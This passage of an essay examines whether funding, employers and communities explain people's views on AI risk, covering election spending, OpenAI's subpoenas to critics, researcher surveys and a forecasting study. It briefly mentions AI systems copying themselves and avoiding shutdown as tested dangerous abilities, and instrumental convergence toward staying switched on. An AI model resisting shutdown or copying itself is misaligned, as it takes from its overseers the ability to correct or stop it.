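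By late June 2026, groups that want more regulation had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, and groups that want less had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

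Stan reports that AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats by the November elections, and Citation Needed attributes $37.6 million to Leading the Future. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive general election, a Senate candidate in South Carolina who received $4.8 million in support, also lost. So in elections, unlike in research, the optimists and the supporters of AI safety have roughly equal sums to spend, and neither side has gained much from its spending.

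### Academic sceptics

Some people who doubt the danger have no company to protect. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked together at Princeton, argued that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay.

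Their research group also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which measures how well AI agents perform tasks. Its website has listed Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences among the funders and thanked OpenAI for free use of its models. Open Philanthropy, AI safety's largest donor, has therefore supported two of the best-known academic sceptics, though for measuring AI and not for writing that essay. Guesses about their opinions based on this list would probably be wrong. They do have a more ordinary interest in the argument, since they wrote a popular book, *AI Snake Oil*, and their reputations depend partly on AI turning out to be less extraordinary than others expect.

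### Interests as weapons

People have explained away opinions about AI by the interests of those who hold them since at least 1950, when Alan Turing replied to nine objections to the idea that machines could think in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that the consequences would be dreadful, so we should hope that machines can't think. Turing observed that people seldom say this openly, and he thought those who believed it needed consolation more than refutation. He suspected that the belief was especially strong in intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

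This is a debunking argument about status instead of money. It would fit some academic sceptics today, but it fits their opponents equally well. Someone who prizes intelligence may refuse to believe that a machine could have it, or may believe that a machine with enough of it could do anything. If the same motive can lead to either opinion, we can't use it to decide which is right. Turing didn't need this argument, because he answered the other objections on their merits.

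Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" takes a more elaborate theory from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported American laws against alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from those laws because the laws removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks AI regulation has both kinds of supporter. His AI Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while his AI bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free software. He thinks the people he called paid doomers are probably bootleggers too. He also thinks the bootleggers usually win, and that the biggest American banks did so after the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

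Andreessen concedes that it isn't enough to question people's motives, and goes on to discuss their arguments. Bootleggers, his own example, made fortunes from Prohibition, but alcohol really does damage the liver. The theory is more useful for examining how a law is drafted, since a bootlegger will want rules that cost one company little and its rivals a lot. David Sacks made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025, when he accused it of using fear to capture regulators. The theory applies equally to deregulation, which has sincere supporters who expect AI to cure diseases and investors who expect to profit, and Andreessen may well be both.

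OpenAI used subpoenas to ask about its critics' donors. In 2025 it was trying to give its business a more conventional for-profit structure, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, was suing it. Encode, a small nonprofit, had criticised the change and helped to draft SB 53. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, a sheriff came to the home of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena for his communications about SB 53 with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked who funded Encode and whether it had any contact with Musk. The Midas Project, another critic of the new structure, received a nearly identical subpoena.

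OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in rivals worth billions of dollars. Calvin answered that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to it. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would have replied "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

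OpenAI also suspected a third group of ties to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street. An investigator who expects to find a hidden backer can see signs of one almost anywhere.

Asking about donors was reasonable in a lawsuit, because a court might want to know whether a group that supports one side is secretly working for it. OpenAI's reason for demanding Calvin's conversations with students about a transparency law is less clear. Even when such demands turn up nothing, a small group has to spend time and pay legal fees to respond. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said publicly of the company's tactics, "this doesn't seem great," though he agreed that Musk was out to get the company.

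O'Leary's call for transparency about donors would apply to the optimists too. OpenAI's president is among the largest known donors to a network whose nonprofit arm does not disclose its donors.

### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

Anyone who is told that billionaires fund their camp can truthfully say "you too", but the camps aren't in the same position.

| Who pays | How much | What the payer could gain | What outsiders can see |
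|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, for AI safety | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Little direct profit, though Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic | The main donors and many of the grants |
| Anthropic, for AI safeguards | $40 million in 2026 | Possibly an advantage over rivals | Its own gifts, but not all of Public First Action's other donors |
| Humanity AI's foundations | $500 million over five years | Little direct profit | The foundations and the shared fund's grants |
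| Technology companies, for AI ethics research | Unknown | A better reputation and perhaps milder laws | Whatever the researchers disclose |
| Leading the Future's donors | About $75 million disclosed | More valuable shares in AI companies | The super PACs' donors, but not the nonprofit arm's |

The parallel is weakest on personal profit. Andreessen will get richer if governments take his advice. The president of the Ford Foundation probably won't, and neither will most people on a Coefficient Giving grant. They have salaries to protect, but a researcher's salary is worth much less than a large share in an AI company. Anthropic is the exception within AI safety, since its owners profit when it sells more AI.

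AI safety looks the most dependent on a single funder. An AI ethicist whom the Ford Foundation turns down can apply to the MacArthur Foundation, a government or a company, although the foundations may increasingly agree now that they share a fund. An AI safety researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down has fewer alternatives, and none nearly as large. If Coefficient Giving's staff are wrong about which dangers matter, the whole field may spend years on the wrong ones. Investors don't depend on grants, but they have put their own money behind a prediction about AI, which may make it harder for them to notice if it is failing.

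All the camps have had trouble with disclosure. In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that Coefficient Giving funds, admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote problems for its FrontierMath test, many of whom hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for it. FAccT has gone further than most by inviting authors, since 2022, to say what part, if any, a funder played at each stage of their research, from designing the study to deciding whether to publish. Young and colleagues said in their own paper that no funder had played any part. They also disclosed that one of them had recently been an intern at Microsoft and that they knew the founder of a competitor of Pymetrics. Readers learn much more from answers like these than from a donor's name, and a safety researcher on a Coefficient Giving grant could give them just as easily.

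## Whether origins and interests predict what people think about AI risk

Knowing who funds a camp doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. If origins and interests cause people's beliefs, as the causal premise requires, researchers with different employers, training and friends should give different answers about AI risk. Such differences wouldn't prove the premise, because people also choose jobs and friends that suit their opinions, but finding only small differences would count against it.

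### Three surveys of AI researchers

The latest large survey comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 authors of AI papers gave in summer 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%.

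An earlier survey seems to contradict this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Of these, 1,321 were asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Another 661 were asked a version that specified losing control of AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. The higher median is odd, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and it suggests that people were giving very rough guesses. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its human comparison when it reported how 241 language models answered the same question.

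AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, and the UCL team asked questions different enough to explain their different results. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can easily worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Results also vary with the wording. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to pick three areas of concern for the years to 2030, 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. A genealogical critic might still say that each team found what its background would lead us to expect. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and Open Philanthropy paid for its survey. The UCL team belongs to a department of science and technology studies and presents its 3% as a "corrective" to AI safety. To show whether background affects results, both teams would have to ask the same people the same questions.

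*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey, with 111 participants, on the reasons for the disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The table shows how answers in the three surveys varied between groups.

| Groups compared | Question | Answers | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia / industry | Chance of extinction or similar | 5% / 5% | Grace and colleagues |
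| First degree in Asia / in North America or Europe | Chance of extinction or similar | 10% / 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Had thought about the subject a lot / a little | Chance of extinction or similar | 9% / 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Think AGI is inevitable / don't | Share most worried about existential risk or alignment | 5% / 1% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Women / men | Share most worried about bias | 8% / 4% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
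| Safety researchers / academics / industry | Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 to 5 | 1.6 / 3.3 / 3.6 | Field |

### Employers and communities

Working for a company seems to make little difference to researchers' views on extinction. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the UCL survey's 3% figure was also consistent between academia and industry. This counts against the idea that commercial interest explains doubts about extinction. It may still explain investors' doubts, since they have far more at stake and no survey here includes enough of them to study. Company researchers did differ in being more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI.

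At least in Field's survey, AI safety researchers hold very different views on AI risk from other respondents. But the safety researchers' averages seem to come from only seven people, since all nine averages are values that seven whole-number answers could produce. The comparison is also partly circular, because people rarely become safety researchers unless they already think the risk is serious.

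Even where groups differ, a person's group predicts their opinion poorly. On the 2023 extinction question, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points, while the medians for people educated in Asia and in North America were only five points apart.

Two of the UCL results give the critics of AI safety some support. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Gebru and Torres would expect this, since they think the hope of paradise and the fear of doom go together. But 51% of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable, so the belief has either spread far beyond the TESCREAL movements or never depended on them. The difference between women and men fits standpoint theory, which the UCL team used to predict that marginalised researchers would have different priorities. The difference shows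 that people's social position can affect which harms they notice, though 92% of the women named something other than bias.

None of these surveys compares AI ethics with AI safety, the comparison most relevant to this dispute. *Views on AI aren't binary* suggests what such a comparison might find. The essay traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to effective altruism and to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. It identifies the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the two groups' main disagreements. It also describes ideological sorting, in which people's opinions increasingly come in fixed bundles. Sorting would make people's views easier to predict from their community, but it wouldn't change how well supported those views are. The essay presents no data, so this remains a hypothesis.

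### Whether doubters just haven't read the arguments

People in AI safety also have a debunking explanation for their doubters, which appeals to ignorance rather than money. Field asked participants how well they knew certain technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement.

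The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. With a sample of 111, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read what AI safety researchers write.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field couldn't show that any of the texts had an effect. This counts slightly against the idea that doubters would change their minds if they knew the arguments, though five minutes of reading is not much exposure.

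Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the subject had a higher median estimate of the risk. They acknowledge that thinking about the danger could reveal it, or that worried people could think about it more. Elsewhere their paper reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, which suggests a far bigger gap. But it also gives that group's median as 5%, and the two figures can't both be right.

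### Who answers a survey

People with strong opinions about AI may be more likely than others to answer questions about it, or less likely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) shows how much this could affect results. Before the event, the audience answered a question very like the one in the 2023 survey, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. The wording and date differed a little, but the gap is probably mainly because people who attend an event on AI and extinction tend to be worried already.

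Grace and colleagues took precautions against attracting mainly people who were already worried about AI. Their invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and they offered $50 for taking part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that participants who had thought little or hardly at all about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure. This is a good answer, better than any assurance about the funder, but it doesn't cover the 85% of invitees who didn't reply.

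Some sceptics chose not to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought they took the doomers' perspective. The six venues also didn't include FAccT or any other AI ethics conference. The UCL survey has the same weakness to a greater degree. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the team analysed only 4,260 answers, or 4.3% of the 99,516 invitations.

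### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

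They asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change was due to the discussion. Of the six worriers who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

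Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, and the worriers gave 88%. They disagreed mainly about what would happen next and how fast. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, such as the loss of half the population, the median worrier put the risk at 40% and the median sceptic at 30%.

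Rosenberg and colleagues connect this to more general habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worriers started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither habit has much to do with eugenics or with who pays anyone's salary. A critic could still ask where people pick up such habits. One plausible source is a community that rewards long chains of theoretical reasoning.

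This study can't answer that question because of how it recruited people. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism suggested the worried participants, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. This meant that community and opinion were correlated from the start. To separate them, the institute would need to include worried superforecasters and effective altruists who aren't worried. The funding doesn't seem to have biased the result in the donor's favour, since the sceptics barely changed their views over eight weeks with people from the donor's network.

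One finding does suggest that social ties matter. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable for each person, but if everyone waits for trusted colleagues to go first, the group may respond to evidence very slowly.

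The sceptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical worrier and a typical sceptic by only 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a demonstration, though not exactly what the question described. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be an easy way to find out whether they respond to evidence as they said they would.

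The institute has revisited the larger tournament that preceded this project, in which AI experts were also much more worried than superforecasters. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. This is some reason to doubt the assumption that AI will change things slowly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether fast progress would lead to extinction.

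### What medicine shows about sponsors

Medical researchers have much better evidence about money, because thousands of drug trials address similar questions with different sponsors. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, published "Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome" (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues of 75 papers that compared studies with different sponsors. Studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

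The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on the standard checks, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so sloppy methods don't explain the difference. A company can get a favourable result honestly by choosing a weak competitor to test against or a dose that suits its product. Some of the extra favourable results may also be correct, since companies have reason to spend money on drugs that are likely to work.

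This makes it plausible that sponsors affect AI research too, perhaps through the choice of tests. A donor who believes AI is dangerous might fund tests designed to bring out alarming behaviour, while an AI company might prefer tests its model will pass. Both could influence results without changing any researcher's beliefs. An effect of the size found in medicine would justify giving sponsored results less weight and examining the choice of tests closely, but not ignoring the research. The figure of 1.27 can't simply be applied to AI, where few studies with different sponsors have tested the same claim.

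### Bias in other people

Asking researchers whether money or friends influenced them is unlikely to reveal whether they did. For "The Bias Blind Spot" (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described eight common biases to Stanford students, who rated themselves less prone to them than the average American. In another study, students who had rated themselves better than average on various qualities read that people tend to do this. Afterwards, 63% still called their own ratings accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

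AI researchers may have a similar blind spot. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet most participants gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 5%. Those who blamed misunderstandings could be right about the public, whose fears may come from films, but they were attributing to ignorance a worry that their own profession shared.

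The blind spot helps explain why genealogical critiques persuade the people who make them. Each camp can see how donors and friends might mislead the other camps, while its own opinions feel like a response to the facts. But people have that feeling whether or not their opinions really are a response to the facts, so it isn't evidence either way.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. LeCun had worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s, and Bengio and LeCun were later colleagues at Bell Labs. Few people in AI have more similar intellectual origins, but the three disagree widely about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe. *The Economics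 of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate at about 50% and LeCun's at zero.

Their employers may not explain this. LeCun was working for Meta when he dismissed the risk, but Hinton came to fear AI while still at Google, and felt free to talk about it only after he left. An employer may therefore affect what people say in public more than what they think. That would fit the anonymous surveys, in which academics and company researchers gave much the same answers about extinction.

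Hinton and Bengio's conclusion also went against their interests in one respect. Hinton told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and few scientists want to believe that their greatest achievement endangers everyone. But the warnings have since brought both men a lot of attention, so they have an interest in standing by what they said. Three famous people are also a tiny sample, and we hear about them partly because their disagreement is dramatic.

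Estimates also vary widely among people with closer ties to the TESCREAL movements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. The paper takes its list from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and these people weren't all answering the same question. Still, people who share this background give estimates from 10% to almost 100%, so the background can't explain much about anyone's estimate, though it might explain why none of them is close to zero.

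### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

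The Center for AI Safety has received grants from Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic. If that stake decided what grantees said, as a simple theory of interests would predict, the Center would have been unlikely to organise the statement. The statement also counts against the idea that AI safety exists to make companies like Anthropic look responsible.

The statement is weaker evidence about beliefs because it concerns a company's conduct, which people can object to for opposite reasons. A safety researcher may think Anthropic is building something deadly, while an accelerationist may think it exaggerates the danger to win favourable regulation. Both can sign without agreeing about extinction, so the list of names shows that camps can form unexpected alliances, but not that background has no effect on forecasts.

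### What a decisive study would measure

Timing would help to separate causes from effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a long-running panel of experts who have been asked, among other things, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. If the institute also recorded when panel members changed jobs, funders or social circles, it could see whether their estimates shifted before or after those changes. A researcher whose estimate rises before joining an AI safety group probably joined out of concern about the risk. If estimates usually rise after people join, the group may be changing their minds.

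A lottery would provide stronger evidence. An AI safety fellowship with twice as many suitable applicants as places could draw names at random and ask all the applicants to estimate the risk before the draw, a year later and five years later. Since chance decided who got in, a lasting difference between the fellows and the other applicants would almost certainly come from the fellowship. An AI ethics institute and an AI company could do the same with their own programmes, so that every camp faced the same test.

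The study would have to be large, because individual estimates in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. A simple comparison would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift. Adjusting for each person's first estimate would reduce that number, but most programmes would still have to combine several years of applicants.

A shift would establish only the causal premise, since a good course also changes people's minds. The researchers would also have to test how well people judged evidence afterwards, by scoring their predictions of what AI systems will be able to do within a year and by checking how they responded to both alarming and reassuring safety results. If the fellows became more worried and their predictions improved, they probably learned something. If they became more worried, predicted no better than the applicants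 who lost the draw, and noticed only the alarming results, a critic would have good evidence for debunking their increased worry.
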